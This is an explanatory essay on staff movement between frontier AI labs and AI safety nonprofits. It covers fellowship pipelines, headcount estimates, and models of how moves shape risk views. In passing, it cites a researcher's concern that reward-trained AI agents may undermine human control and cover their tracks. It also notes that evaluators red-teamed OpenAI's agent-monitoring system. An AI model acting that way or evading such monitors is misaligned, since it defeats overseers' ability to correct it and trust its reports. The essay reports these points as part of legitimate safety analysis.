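# Movement of people between frontier AI labs and safety nonprofits, and its effect on views of AI risk

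## The labs, the nonprofits and the kinds of movement between them

A handful of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Safety nonprofits study and test those systems, fund research into their dangers, or campaign to slow their development. Researchers, managers and grantmakers move between the companies and the nonprofits, and a few hold posts at both at once. These people write many of the forecasts and arguments from which governments, journalists and newcomers learn how dangerous AI might be, so it matters whether changing employers also changes their forecasts.

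A *frontier lab* is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. They count as labs because of what they build, whatever their legal form. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company that grew out of it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors may weigh the public good alongside shareholders' returns.

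A *safety nonprofit* is a non-commercial organization that works on risks from advanced AI. The term covers several kinds of group. Research groups, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Outside evaluators test the labs' models or review the labs' safety claims. The main example is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. METR is funded by donations and has taken no money from AI companies, but they give it a good deal of free access to their models. Think tanks such as the RAND Corporation and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace advise governments on AI and many other subjects.

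The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, put its grants to the field at $330 million by 2023. Advocacy groups try to change public opinion and the law. One of them, the Future of Life Institute, published an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in AI development.

The *AI safety community* is made up of the people and organisations, inside and outside the labs, who work mainly on preventing severe harm from advanced AI. A researcher who moves from METR to Anthropic's safety team changes employer but stays in the community.

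### What a risk view consists of

A person's *risk view* has at least four parts: how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, how soon it could come, what would cause it, and what people should do about it. People often reduce all of this to a single percentage.

Paul Christiano, a researcher who founded ARC and had earlier led alignment work at OpenAI, set out his views on AI risk when he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the probability of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He said these figures were subjective beliefs and did not come from a model. He thought AI might take over all AI research within several months to several years, and that superintelligence could follow within six months of that. He was concerned that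 developers train AI agents to collect as much reward as they can, which may give the agents a motive to undermine human control and cover their tracks. Very fast progress would leave little time to fix this. He wanted developers to improve their safeguards, slow down where necessary and share evidence about risk, and governments to coordinate at home and abroad. He also meant to push for this himself as a member of OpenAI's safety committee.

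A person can change any one of these parts without changing the rest. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, on a team that examined the beliefs behind the funder's AI grants. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalled an early summary of the hypotheses the team was testing: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." The first two are about timing, the third is about the scale of the change, and the last covers both the probability and the cause of disaster. The summary doesn't cover what to do, which is the subject of much of the disagreement inside the community.

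Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes many of the colleagues who remained as terrified by the systems they were building, and cites Evan Hubinger, Benton's manager at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. Benton shared the fear, so it would be hard to distinguish Benton from Hubinger by level of alarm alone. Benton concluded from this fear that outsiders must be able to check the companies, and that the place to work on this was an evaluator.

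In 2023, the chief executives of the top AI companies signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But when the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in an open letter that same year, the companies continued training.

Percentages are also comparable only if the event and deadline are specified. Hubinger's figure, as Benton reports it, is for AI killing everyone and has no date. Christiano's figures are for loss of control within one or three years, after which, he wrote, most people could die. Two people with the same beliefs could give different percentages if they were asked about different events or deadlines. Researchers who ignore this when comparing lab staff with nonprofit staff may find a difference where none exists, or miss a real one.

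### How the two sides came to overlap

The AI safety community is older than the labs. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, at first to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outdoes humans at any cognitive task. By 2005 its staff had concluded that AGI might destroy humanity, and they began working to prevent that. In the same decade the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. His book *Superintelligence* (2014), which drew heavily on ideas from both groups, brought the subject to a much larger readership. For years a small group of private donors funded most of this work.

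Yudkowsky did the most to spread worry about AGI, but he also helped DeepMind find money. According to Campos and Schiff, he introduced two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, to Peter Thiel, who was then MIRI's lead donor. Thiel became the first investor in DeepMind, which started in 2010 and was the first company with the stated mission of building AGI.

OpenAI followed in 2015. Christiano and another researcher, Dario Amodei, were both at its founding dinner, and each later led its safety team. Holden Karnofsky built up the AI programme at Open Philanthropy, which made an early grant to OpenAI. Campos and Schiff treat the three as the leading representatives of a second outlook within the community. MIRI's circle held that alignment was extremely hard and that AI would at some point improve in a sudden leap. The newer group thought the technical problems were more tractable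 and expected gradual progress. If they were right, it made sense to run experiments on real models and to work closely with the companies that had them.

In this account, people already held the milder outlook when they joined OpenAI, and it shaped the lab in its first few years. This is some evidence that people's views influenced their careers, but it is weak because the chapter is an outline history and gives no dated record of what each person believed before and after being hired.

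The group at OpenAI split up. On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" for a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. According to Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), Amodei, his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees founded that project, Anthropic, in 2021. Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) reported that it had $124 million in funding by June of that year. Despite the early expectation that it would focus less on products, Anthropic now competes with OpenAI for customers as well as researchers.

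Christiano moved in the other direction, from a lab to a nonprofit. He joined OpenAI in 2017, according to TIME, and left at the end of January 2021. That April he announced ARC, a nonprofit with a staff of one. ARC soon also began testing AI models for dangerous abilities, under the name ARC Evals. In September 2023 ARC Evals announced that it would become independent, and according to METR's own chronology it took the name METR on 4 December 2023. Beth Barnes, who founded METR and runs it, had worked at OpenAI and, before that, with DeepMind's chief scientist, according to METR's *Beth Barnes*. METR now reviews Anthropic's risk reports and probes OpenAI's monitoring systems, and it exists largely because of people who once worked at OpenAI.

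After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the advantage in attracting researchers shifted to the companies. They had the computing power and the data, and they could pay far more than any nonprofit, so researchers who wanted to study the strongest models had good reasons to apply there.

### Kinds of tie, and which of them count as movement

The simplest link between the labs and the nonprofits is a person leaving one for a full-time job at the other. Carlsmith left a funder in October 2025 and joined Anthropic the next month to help design the character of its Claude models. Benton moved in the other direction, from Anthropic to METR, and Christiano also went from a lab to a nonprofit when he left OpenAI. Some of the departures described above were not moves of this kind. Amodei's group went from one lab to another, and METR's separation from ARC moved staff between two nonprofits.

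A second kind of movement is onto boards and trusts. As a member of the OpenAI Foundation board, Christiano also sits on its safety and security committee, which oversees safety practice across OpenAI, and attends the company's own board as a non-voting observer. He also advises the US government's AI testing centre, where he recuses himself from all OpenAI matters and from model evaluations. Anthropic's equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five members have no financial stake in the company and can choose a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, and Christiano, as founder of ARC, among the first trustees.

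A trustee can also become an employee of the lab. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was president of the Carnegie Endowment when he became a trustee in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Months later, he left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, in charge of its policy work and its dealings with governments. Anthropic said the trust would choose his successor in the usual way.

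Advisory roles are looser ties than employment. Christiano was a technical advisor to METR and a member of its board, though he is no longer affiliated, according to METR's *Paul Christiano*. He had already left OpenAI when he took on these roles, so they connected METR with a former OpenAI employee but gave OpenAI no say.

Fellowships bring in people at the start of their careers. The best-known programme, SERI MATS, pairs candidates with experienced mentors and, according to Campos and Schiff, teaches them AI safety research skills over six months. If the mentor works at a lab, the fellow may pick up a lab researcher's habits and assumptions without being employed there.

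Grants can connect organisations without anyone changing jobs. *Alignment Research Center*, a wiki entry last edited in July 2022, records more than $260,000 in funding from Open Philanthropy to ARC. That grant connected two nonprofits, but grants can also connect a nonprofit to a lab, as Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI did.

In a newer arrangement that fits none of these headings, people work among a lab's staff but stay on a nonprofit's payroll. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR what it called employee-like access. The team sees confidential company material, and METR publishes its conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity (shares or share options) in the company they assess. OpenAI has allowed something similar on a smaller scale. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another nonprofit,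 spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for misbehaviour.

A person moves between labs and nonprofits by taking a job on the other side, or a seat on a body that governs an organisation there. Seats need to be counted separately because the holder often keeps the old job. Advisory work, grants and embedded access are ties rather than movement, and so is a fellowship unless it places someone from one side in a post on the other. These ties still matter, since a person can absorb a lab's way of thinking in meetings as well as by working there. But if they were counted together with job changes, readers couldn't tell how many people had moved.

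Even when someone's views clearly change after a move, the move may not be the cause. In mid-November 2026, two months after joining the OpenAI Foundation's board, Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of an AI takeover in the next year looked more like 10% than 1%, and that developers should for now stop improving their training algorithms. His September figure had been 4%. He spoke as a private citizen, and his reasons included several hundred mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). The increase runs against the expectation that a seat at a lab makes people complacent, but it doesn't prove that joining the board alarmed him, since he could have read about the mathematics anywhere.

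Researchers call it *sorting* when people with certain views choose certain employers, or those employers choose them, and nobody's mind changes. *Influence* is a change of view that comes from the people, information or incentives around a person, including true information that outsiders cannot see. A person may also keep the same view but stop voicing it, which looks like a change of mind to everyone else. All of these can produce the same pattern of who works where and who sounds worried, so the pattern alone does not show whether movement changes what the community believes or only where people with those beliefs work.

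## How many people move, and in which direction

No organisation appears to keep a running count of the people who move between frontier labs and safety nonprofits. People have collected related figures for other purposes. Training programmes advertise how their graduates have done, volunteers count names on staff pages, a venture capital firm tracks engineers, and one former employee counted the colleagues who had left. Few of these figures separate labs from nonprofits, and almost none come from tracking the same person from one to the other.

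### Where trainees end up

Training programmes should be the easiest source to check, because they know who their graduates are. The MATS fellowship had trained more than 450 researchers by autumn 2025. MATS reported at the time that 80% of those who finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. More than 200 of them had gone to employers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, RAND, METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Because that total combines labs, nonprofits and government, it doesn't show whether more went to labs or to nonprofits. By mid-2026 MATS had trained more than 500 people, but a call for applicants from that time repeated the 80% figure for the same pre-2025 group, which leaves out everyone who finished in 2025 or later.

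In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 people (46%) replied. Of these, 49% had a job or internship in AI alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. One person (1.4%) worked on AI capabilities, meaning making models more powerful. The first group included most of the respondents who were safety staff at labs and most who were nonprofit staff. MATS also followed up with 36 fellows who had stayed on for an extension in 2024, and 33% were doing independent research about five months after the programme. A large minority of early graduates had therefore joined neither a lab nor a nonprofit when surveyed.

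The newest survey has a column for frontier labs, but its figures are hard to believe and can't support an estimate of how many graduates go to labs. MATS polled its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and broke down 106 of the 123 replies by cohort. The share at frontier labs ranges from 50% to 100% across cohorts, which works out to about 86 of the 106 people. In the same table, about 95% of respondents work at an AI safety organisation, while the written summary puts that share at "50–80%+". Either the lab and safety organisation categories overlap heavily or someone has miscoded them. MATS also warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply.

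The best breakdown of where fellows work comes from outside the fellowship programmes. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay collected the LinkedIn profiles of 647 former fellows from nine programmes, 218 of them from MATS. About 80% worked in AI safety, mostly at nonprofits. In reply to a reader, Clay estimated that 4.5% of the fellows, around 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. More than 40% of all the fellows therefore worked at nonprofits, and less than 40% had safety jobs elsewhere, including at labs, governments, universities and other companies.

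Clay calls these results directional, and they are rough. AI tools extracted some of the data, and Clay then judged by eye, without a formal definition, whether each person worked in AI safety. The profiles include people who were still on a fellowship and leave out anyone who hadn't listed their fellowship on LinkedIn. Also, 21.5% of the people in the sample had done at least one other fellowship, so adding the programmes' figures together could count the same person's success two or three times.

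Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs a five-month fellowship called Astra. According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, over 80% of the first cohort now work full-time in AI safety. Their employers are again a mixture of three labs, nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research, and the American and British government institutes that test AI models. Constellation does not give the size of the cohort or the number at each employer.

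Astra is hard to classify as either a nonprofit or a lab pipeline, because the same team at Constellation supports Astra and the Anthropic and OpenAI fellowships. Some lab researchers also appear among Astra's mentors through their own companies' programmes, as Joe Benton did for Anthropic before leaving for METR.

Only Anthropic gives a figure for moves to a single employer, in this case Anthropic itself. More than 200 people have taken part in its four-month fellowship since early 2025, and Anthropic reports that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts later joined the company full-time to work on safety. At that rate, 200 fellows would mean about 70 hires, though the 200 may include people who were still fellows at the time. Anthropic has also helped many others into safety work elsewhere, but it doesn't say how many.

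Anthropic's job adverts use a different measure, the share of fellows who received a full-time offer. One advert gave this as over 40% in previous cohorts, and another, from mid-2026, as 25–50%. Fellows can decline offers, so the share hired may be lower. The earliest percentages must also be based on very few people, since Anthropic planned a first cohort of only 10 to 15. The company also looks for applicants who would be interested in a job there, so a high hiring rate partly reflects selection before the fellowship began.

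### The size of the field, and the labs' share of it

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the newest attempt to count the whole field, dates from September 2025 and estimates that the field has about 1,100 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one). About 600 do technical research, and 500 do policy, governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same author estimated a total of 400 for 2022. The author reached these numbers by listing every organisation that turned up in a search, looking at its staff page, LinkedIn presence and publications, and then making what the author calls an intuitive guess.

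Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI together account for only 105 people in this count, just under a tenth of the field. Anthropic has 40 of the 604 technical staff, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, and DeepMind and OpenAI each have another 10 people in governance. Among the nonprofits, METR has 31 technical staff, Redwood Research 10 and ARC 4. A single move therefore matters far more to a nonprofit than to a lab. If one researcher left ARC for Anthropic, ARC would lose a quarter of its technical staff.

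Several readers thought the lab figures were too low. One put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. Another was surprised that the analysis counted so few people at Anthropic and DeepMind, and the author agreed that the labs' rapid growth might have led to an underestimate. A third noticed that the new analysis had revised the numbers for past years upward, and suggested that the current total might therefore be 50–100% too low. The author replied that part of the revision came from a shortcut in the new model, which gives each organisation its present number of staff for every year since it was founded. This inflates the numbers for early years, so the headline growth rate of 21% a year for technical staff is probably too low.

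Six months later, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson made a rough estimate of safety staffing at the labs alone in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026). *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, puts the estimate at about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%.

About 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI, where the 2025 analysis counted 25. Hiring is unlikely to explain an eightfold difference in six months. The two counts probably differ in what they include as safety work, and Mentat points out that Olson's has no definition. If Olson's 373 replaces the 105 in the 2025 analysis and every other organisation stays the same, the labs' share of the field rises from just under 10% to about 27%.

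The share is probably rising on either definition. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, said in a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year and that FAR AI, a nonprofit, was doubling. He gave no head counts, and a team can't triple every year for long. Still, both rates are several times that of the field as a whole, and the lab's is higher than the nonprofit's.

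### Does Anthropic employ most of the talent?

In April 2026 a writer on LessWrong, an online forum where many people in the AI safety community publish, claimed that Anthropic had employed the largest share of the field's talent in 2024, weighted by skill, and clearly employed a majority by 2026. The writer added that the community no longer existed independently of Anthropic. The post included no list of people and no weights.

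An earlier forum commenter estimated that Anthropic employed around 55% of safety people, counting only those within effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. The commenter had kept private spreadsheets over several years and checked the result with others. A simpler count, which listed organisations and their full-time staff, gave a substantially higher share, but the commenter considered it an overcount. One person who replied doubted the 55% figure, especially if it was meant to cover non-technical staff.

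Commenters on the April post mostly criticised its conclusion. One called it an exaggeration and pointed to the many safety organisations other than Anthropic. Another considered the weaker claim that only Anthropic and its close partners still have much effect on events, and found it plausible for technical work but false for governance, policy, forecasting and public opinion.

Nobody in either exchange said how much more a skilled person should count, and the answer depends almost entirely on that. Suppose the field has 100 people, 30 of them at one lab and 70 elsewhere. Suppose too that 20 of the 100 are outstanding and that 15 of those 20 work at the lab. If an outstanding researcher counts as much as six ordinary ones, the lab has 15 × 6 + 15 × 1 = 105 points. Everyone else has 5 × 6 + 65 × 1 = 95. The lab therefore has 105 points out of 200, or 52.5% of the talent, with 30% of the people.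 Other weights give other answers:

| Weight of an outstanding researcher | Lab's points | Everyone else's points | Lab's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain head count) | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| 3 | 60 | 80 | 43% |
| 6 | 105 | 95 | 52.5% |
| 10 | 165 | 115 | 59% |

Everyone has the same job in every row. Anthropic will appear to dominate the field to a reader who thinks a few brilliant researchers produce most of the progress, but not to one who thinks the work needs many competent people.

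If Anthropic has 40 of 604 technical researchers, as in the 2025 analysis, the April claim that it holds a majority requires its average researcher to count for more than 14 people elsewhere (564 divided by 40), which is hard to believe. But if Anthropic's true number were 200 and the number elsewhere were still 564, a weight of just under 3 would be enough. The head count is therefore as much in doubt as the weighting.

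A researcher's skill is also hard to separate from their employer's resources. A researcher with the strongest models and plenty of computing power will usually produce more impressive results than the same researcher without them. Anyone who ranks researchers by recent output will therefore mistake some of the effect of these resources for skill, and will conclude that talent is concentrated wherever the resources are.

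Anthropic may employ most of the people who do technical safety research on large models, though no one has shown this. It is much less likely to employ most of the field as a whole, because about 45% of the people in the 2025 count do non-technical work, and the count lists none of them at Anthropic.

### Moves between labs, and out of OpenAI

The best-known figures on direction cover engineers who move between labs, and come from a 2025 hiring report by SignalFire, a venture capital firm. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reports that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic engineers were to leave for OpenAI. For DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to 1. Anthropic had also kept 80% of the people it had hired over the previous two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI.

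A ratio doesn't show how many people moved, because eight engineers against one gives the same ratio as 800 against 100. It can also be misleading when the companies differ in size. If a lab has 4,000 engineers, a rival has 1,000, and 2% of each leave for the other, 80 people go one way and 20 go the other. The ratio is 4 to 1, although engineers at both companies are equally likely to switch. Nolan's reference to likelihood suggests that SignalFire adjusted for company size, but Nolan doesn't explain the method.

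More fundamentally, these numbers leave out nonprofits, so they don't measure movement between nonprofits and labs. They also cover engineers in general, most of whom presumably don't work on safety. Nolan lists several things that may have drawn people to Anthropic, including its commitment to safety, the autonomy it gives researchers, flexible working and the popularity of its Claude models with developers. The ratios can't show which of these mattered, so they are weak evidence that engineers chose labs based on their views of AI risk.

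*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) covers leaders rather than engineers. One chapter maps the jobs, research collaborations and investments that link about 60 named people in key leadership roles and around 40 organisations. OpenAI is at the centre of the network, as the origin and destination of more moves than any other organisation. The chapter names seven people who went from Google Brain, a research group at Google, to OpenAI, and ten who went from OpenAI to Anthropic, eight of them around the time Anthropic was founded.

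Some people also returned to the lab they had left. Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz left OpenAI for Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, and went back in January 2026. Turnover at this level is quick. Anthropic's founders had spent two to four years at OpenAI before leaving, and the Thinking Machines group had averaged about three to four years.

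Fletcher and Khan conclude from these careers that OpenAI's more safety-minded people tend to leave for Anthropic or new companies, while the commercially minded stay or come back. If so, that would be people sorting themselves on a large scale. But they don't explain how they decided who was safety-minded, and if they judged it partly by where people went, the finding is circular. Sixty leaders are also a poor guide to the thousands of people who work under them. The network counts investments and collaborations as links too, so its density doesn't measure how often people change jobs. The chapter covers moves between labs and from labs to start-ups, but it doesn't describe anyone leaving a lab for a safety nonprofit.

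One count covers safety researchers leaving a lab, though it is now more than two years old. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI and quit in April 2024, told Fortune that August that about 30 people at the company had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence and only about 16 were left. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, named ten of those who had gone, including Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The two had led the "superalignment" team, whose job was to find ways to control AI far more capable than people.

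Losing about 14 of 30 people, or 47%, is a very high rate for a few months. But the figure relies on what one former employee, Kokotajlo, knew about colleagues. OpenAI's spokesperson defended its safety record but didn't give a different count. Kokotajlo's figures cover only staff working on long-term risk, not those working on the safety of existing products, and they don't show whether OpenAI hired anyone to replace the people who left. After OpenAI dissolved the superalignment group, some of the researchers who stayed moved to other teams and did similar work there.

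Goldman didn't trace where people went after they left, but Fletcher and Khan did for three of the ten. Leike joined Anthropic, as did John Schulman, who soon left for Thinking Machines Lab, and Sutskever co-founded another company, Safe Superintelligence. Kokotajlo went into nonprofit work. In a testimonial for Constellation, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, say they first worked with Kokotajlo through the Astra fellowship, where they began the scenario that became *AI 2027*.

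## How movement could change a community's views

At least five mechanisms could link where people work to what they believe about AI risk, and only some involve an error. One is sorting, in which lab staff and nonprofit staff already hold different views when they start work. Sorting doesn't require anyone to reason badly, but an outsider who hears mostly from one group may misjudge what the whole community thinks.

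*Deference* means adopting a view because people you trust hold it. This is often sensible, since nobody can check every argument about AI risk. It goes wrong when people defer to status rather than knowledge, or when they treat ten colleagues' opinions as independent when they all came from the same person. Deference can also happen outside labs. Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, published *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), a critical history of alignment research, on LessWrong in August 2026. One commenter thought that many junior researchers had taken up "control" research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, because Redwood Research did it. The commenter argued that these researchers hadn't understood Redwood's reasons and so had partly wasted their time.

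*Motivated reasoning* means reaching a conclusion because you want it to be true, usually without noticing. A lab employee with valuable shares and close friends at work has reasons to hope the lab is doing good. Nonprofit staff have a motive to stay worried, because donors who give out of fear of catastrophe may stop if the staff are no longer afraid. Motivated reasoning is a bias even when the conclusion is correct, because the person would have reached it on weaker evidence.

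People may also *learn from private information*. Lab staff see unreleased models, internal test results, and what managers do when safety costs money. This could make them more or less worried about AI risk. If they interpret the information correctly, their change of view isn't bias, but outsiders who can't see the evidence may suspect that it is.

Geoffrey Irving's move from OpenAI to DeepMind is a good example, though it was between two labs and concerned the power of AI more than its dangers. According to Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, quoted in *What just happened?*, Irving knew that OpenAI had already built language models more than ten times larger than GPT-2. Irving couldn't tell the new colleagues this, but did tell them that they needed to do much better. In 2020 Irving and a colleague began work on DeepMind's first large language model. Irving had learned something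 true, but the colleagues could only decide how far to trust Irving, so they were deferring rather than learning it themselves.

Finally, a *common cause* can change everyone's view at once, wherever they work. A new model may be much more capable than expected, or an AI system may cause a serious accident. The mathematical results behind Christiano's higher estimate in November 2026 may have been one such cause. Anyone who studied only people who had recently changed jobs would mistakenly attribute the change in their views to the new job, when it would have happened anyway.

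### Sorting with no change of mind

Suppose 100 people work at safety nonprofits. Half put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and half at 50%, so the average is 30%. Labs then hire 40 of them, 30 from the less worried half and 10 from the more worried half.

The nonprofits now have 20 people at 10% and 40 at 50%, for an average of (20 × 10 + 40 × 50) / 60, or 36.7%. The 40 people who left average (30 × 10 + 10 × 50) / 40, or 20%. No one has changed their mind, and the average of all 100 people is still 30%. But a survey would show a gap of almost 17 points between the two groups, which someone could easily mistake for evidence that working at a lab makes people complacent.

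Sorting can make both sides look more worried. Suppose the labs had 60 safety staff with an average of 10%. When the 40 new people arrive with an average of 20%, the labs' average becomes (60 × 10 + 40 × 20) / 100, or 14%. The nonprofits' average has risen by almost seven points and the labs' by four, though nobody has become more worried.

But the public doesn't hear everyone equally. If journalists and officials hear each of the 40 lab recruits three times as often as each person who stayed, the average they hear is (60 × 36.7 + 3 × 40 × 20) / (60 + 3 × 40), or 25.6%. The community then seems to have become less worried by more than four points. If they instead heard each person who stayed three times as often as each recruit, the average would be 33.6%.

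Labs have press offices and famous researchers, but a person who leaves a lab and criticises it can also get a large audience, so it isn't obvious who gets more attention in practice. In the discussion of *What just happened?*, Jan Kulveit, who works on alignment at Charles University in Prague, gave the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who became well known for joining OpenAI, leaving on principle and then warning people about the risk. Kulveit argued that a Kokotajlo with even more foresight would have refused the job, and hardly anyone would have noticed. If so, people with lab experience get extra attention whether they defend the labs or attack them, and people who never joined get the least.

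### What happens when people average their opinions

*The DeGroot Learning Model* (Wolitzky, 2022) explains a simple model of influence that the statistician Morris DeGroot introduced in 1974. In the model, people repeatedly replace their opinion with a weighted average of their own and their neighbours' opinions, and the weights never change. The weight you put on a neighbour measures how far you defer to them.

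Treat the labs as one person and the nonprofits as another. The labs start by putting the risk at 10% and the nonprofits at 40%. In each round the labs give the nonprofits' figure a weight of 0.1 and their own 0.9, while the nonprofits give the labs' figure a weight of 0.2 and their own 0.8. After one round:

- Labs: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 40 = 13%
- Nonprofits: 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 = 34%

The same calculation gives 15.1% and 29.8% after the second round. The two sides converge on 20%, and each round leaves 70% of the previous gap, so they are less than one percentage point apart after ten rounds.

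The two groups meet at 20% rather than halfway, at 25%, because the nonprofits give the labs' views twice as much weight as the labs give the nonprofits' views. The nonprofits therefore move twice as far in every round. The groups started 30 points apart, so the nonprofits come down by 20 points and the labs go up by 10.

Suppose that several nonprofit employees take jobs at labs and stay friends with their old colleagues, who begin to trust the labs more. If the weight nonprofits give to the labs' views rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the nonprofits move three times as far as the labs do, and the two sides meet at 17.5%. The community's long-run estimate falls by 2.5 points even though nobody has learned anything new about AI. The estimate could also rise. If the recruits persuade the labs to take the nonprofits more seriously, and the weight labs give to the nonprofits' views rises from 0.1 to 0.2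 while the nonprofits' weight on the labs stays at 0.2, the long-run estimate is 25%.

The true level of risk doesn't enter this calculation, so the two sides agree on 20% whether the real chance is 2% or 60%. Golub and Jackson's *Naïve Learning in Social Networks* examines when this kind of averaging reaches the truth. Averaging can work in a large network if people start with independent estimates whose errors cancel out and no small group has too much influence. A prominent group that everyone listens to prevents this, because its errors never cancel. In the first example, the labs' starting figure has two-thirds of the weight in the consensus, so two-thirds of any error in it carries over.

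The averaging also counts some opinions more than once. In the second round, the nonprofits hear 13% from the labs and treat it as a new opinion, although it partly reflects their own earlier figure. Careful reasoners would try to correct for this, but that would be difficult in a community where people meet constantly and seldom say where they got an idea.

The weights in DeGroot's model are fixed, whereas *Dynamic Opinion Aggregation* points out that the people who influence someone often depend on that person's current stance. For example, a researcher who grows more alarmed may stop listening to friends at the labs. The model also leaves out new evidence, rewards for holding particular opinions, and people who hide what they think. It makes agreement almost inevitable, but MIRI and the researchers around Christiano have disagreed for years about how hard alignment is. People on both sides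 evidently have their own reasons for their views and don't simply average them with other people's. The model is more useful for showing how a change in trust could shift opinion than for predicting where opinion will end up.

### How an industry can shift a field without persuading anyone

Companies can also change what a field believes by supporting people who already tend to agree with them. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) calls this "industrial selection" and illustrates it with a disaster in heart medicine.

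An irregular heartbeat comes before most heart attacks, so in the 1970s many cardiologists thought that drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats would save lives. Bernard Lown at Harvard, who had proposed the idea, was cautious about it. His group wanted to treat only high-risk patients and to test the drugs by counting deaths, which took years and cost a great deal. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more enthusiastic and judged the drugs by whether they suppressed irregular heartbeats, which took only days or weeks.

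Drug companies chose to work with Morganroth and Winkle. They arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate such drugs, and paid for more studies that used the quick measure. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept his funding, published prolifically and later sat on government advisory panels. In 1989, a large randomised trial showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By then, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

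Morganroth had recommended the same methods before taking the companies' money. In Holman and Bruner's reading, the companies could find honest researchers whose methods suited them and make those researchers more productive, so they didn't need to corrupt anyone.

To check that this could work without any unconscious bias, they simulated a community of 20 researchers choosing between two treatments. The better one succeeds 50% of the time and the worse one 45%. The researchers update their beliefs rationally on their own results and their neighbours', but they measure success differently, and some methods make the worse treatment look good. Now and then someone leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of an existing researcher. Newcomers are more likely to copy researchers who run more trials. Industry pays for extra trials by anyone whose method makes its product look good enough.

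Suppose all 20 researchers run 75 trials a round and five use a flattering method. A newcomer has a 25% chance of learning that method. If industry pays for 100 more trials from each of the five, they run 875 of the community's 2,000 trials, and the chance rises to 44%. In the simulations, more industry money made the community less likely to settle on the better treatment. Money had no such effect when everyone used the same method, because industry then had no methods to choose between. An independent funder that backed the most productive researchers made the community even less likely to settle on the better treatment, since industry had helped make those researchers productive. Independent funding helped only when the funder ignored the work industry had paid for.

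AI labs can select in a similar way. They decide whom to hire, whom to give computing power and whom to accept as fellows, and those people may later train others. In the comments on *What just happened?*, Kulveit suggested that Kulveit's own group lost out by not working on capabilities. At a retreat in early 2023, the group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, but it didn't publish them and turned to theoretical work instead. It then had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Kulveit thinks that if the group had pursued those ideas, it would probably have grown and its members would have become richer and better known. This is one participant's guess about what would have happened, and the group's funding has improved since the start of 2026.

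The comparison with heart drugs is imperfect. Labs employ people who are very frightened of AI, such as Hubinger, so they can't be selecting only for low estimates of risk. They may select for methods that are useful to a company whatever the researcher fears, such as experiments on large models. Holman and Bruner also knew from the deaths in a trial which treatment was worse. Nobody has a comparable test of which approach to AI safety works, so labs could be selecting for a good approach or a bad one.

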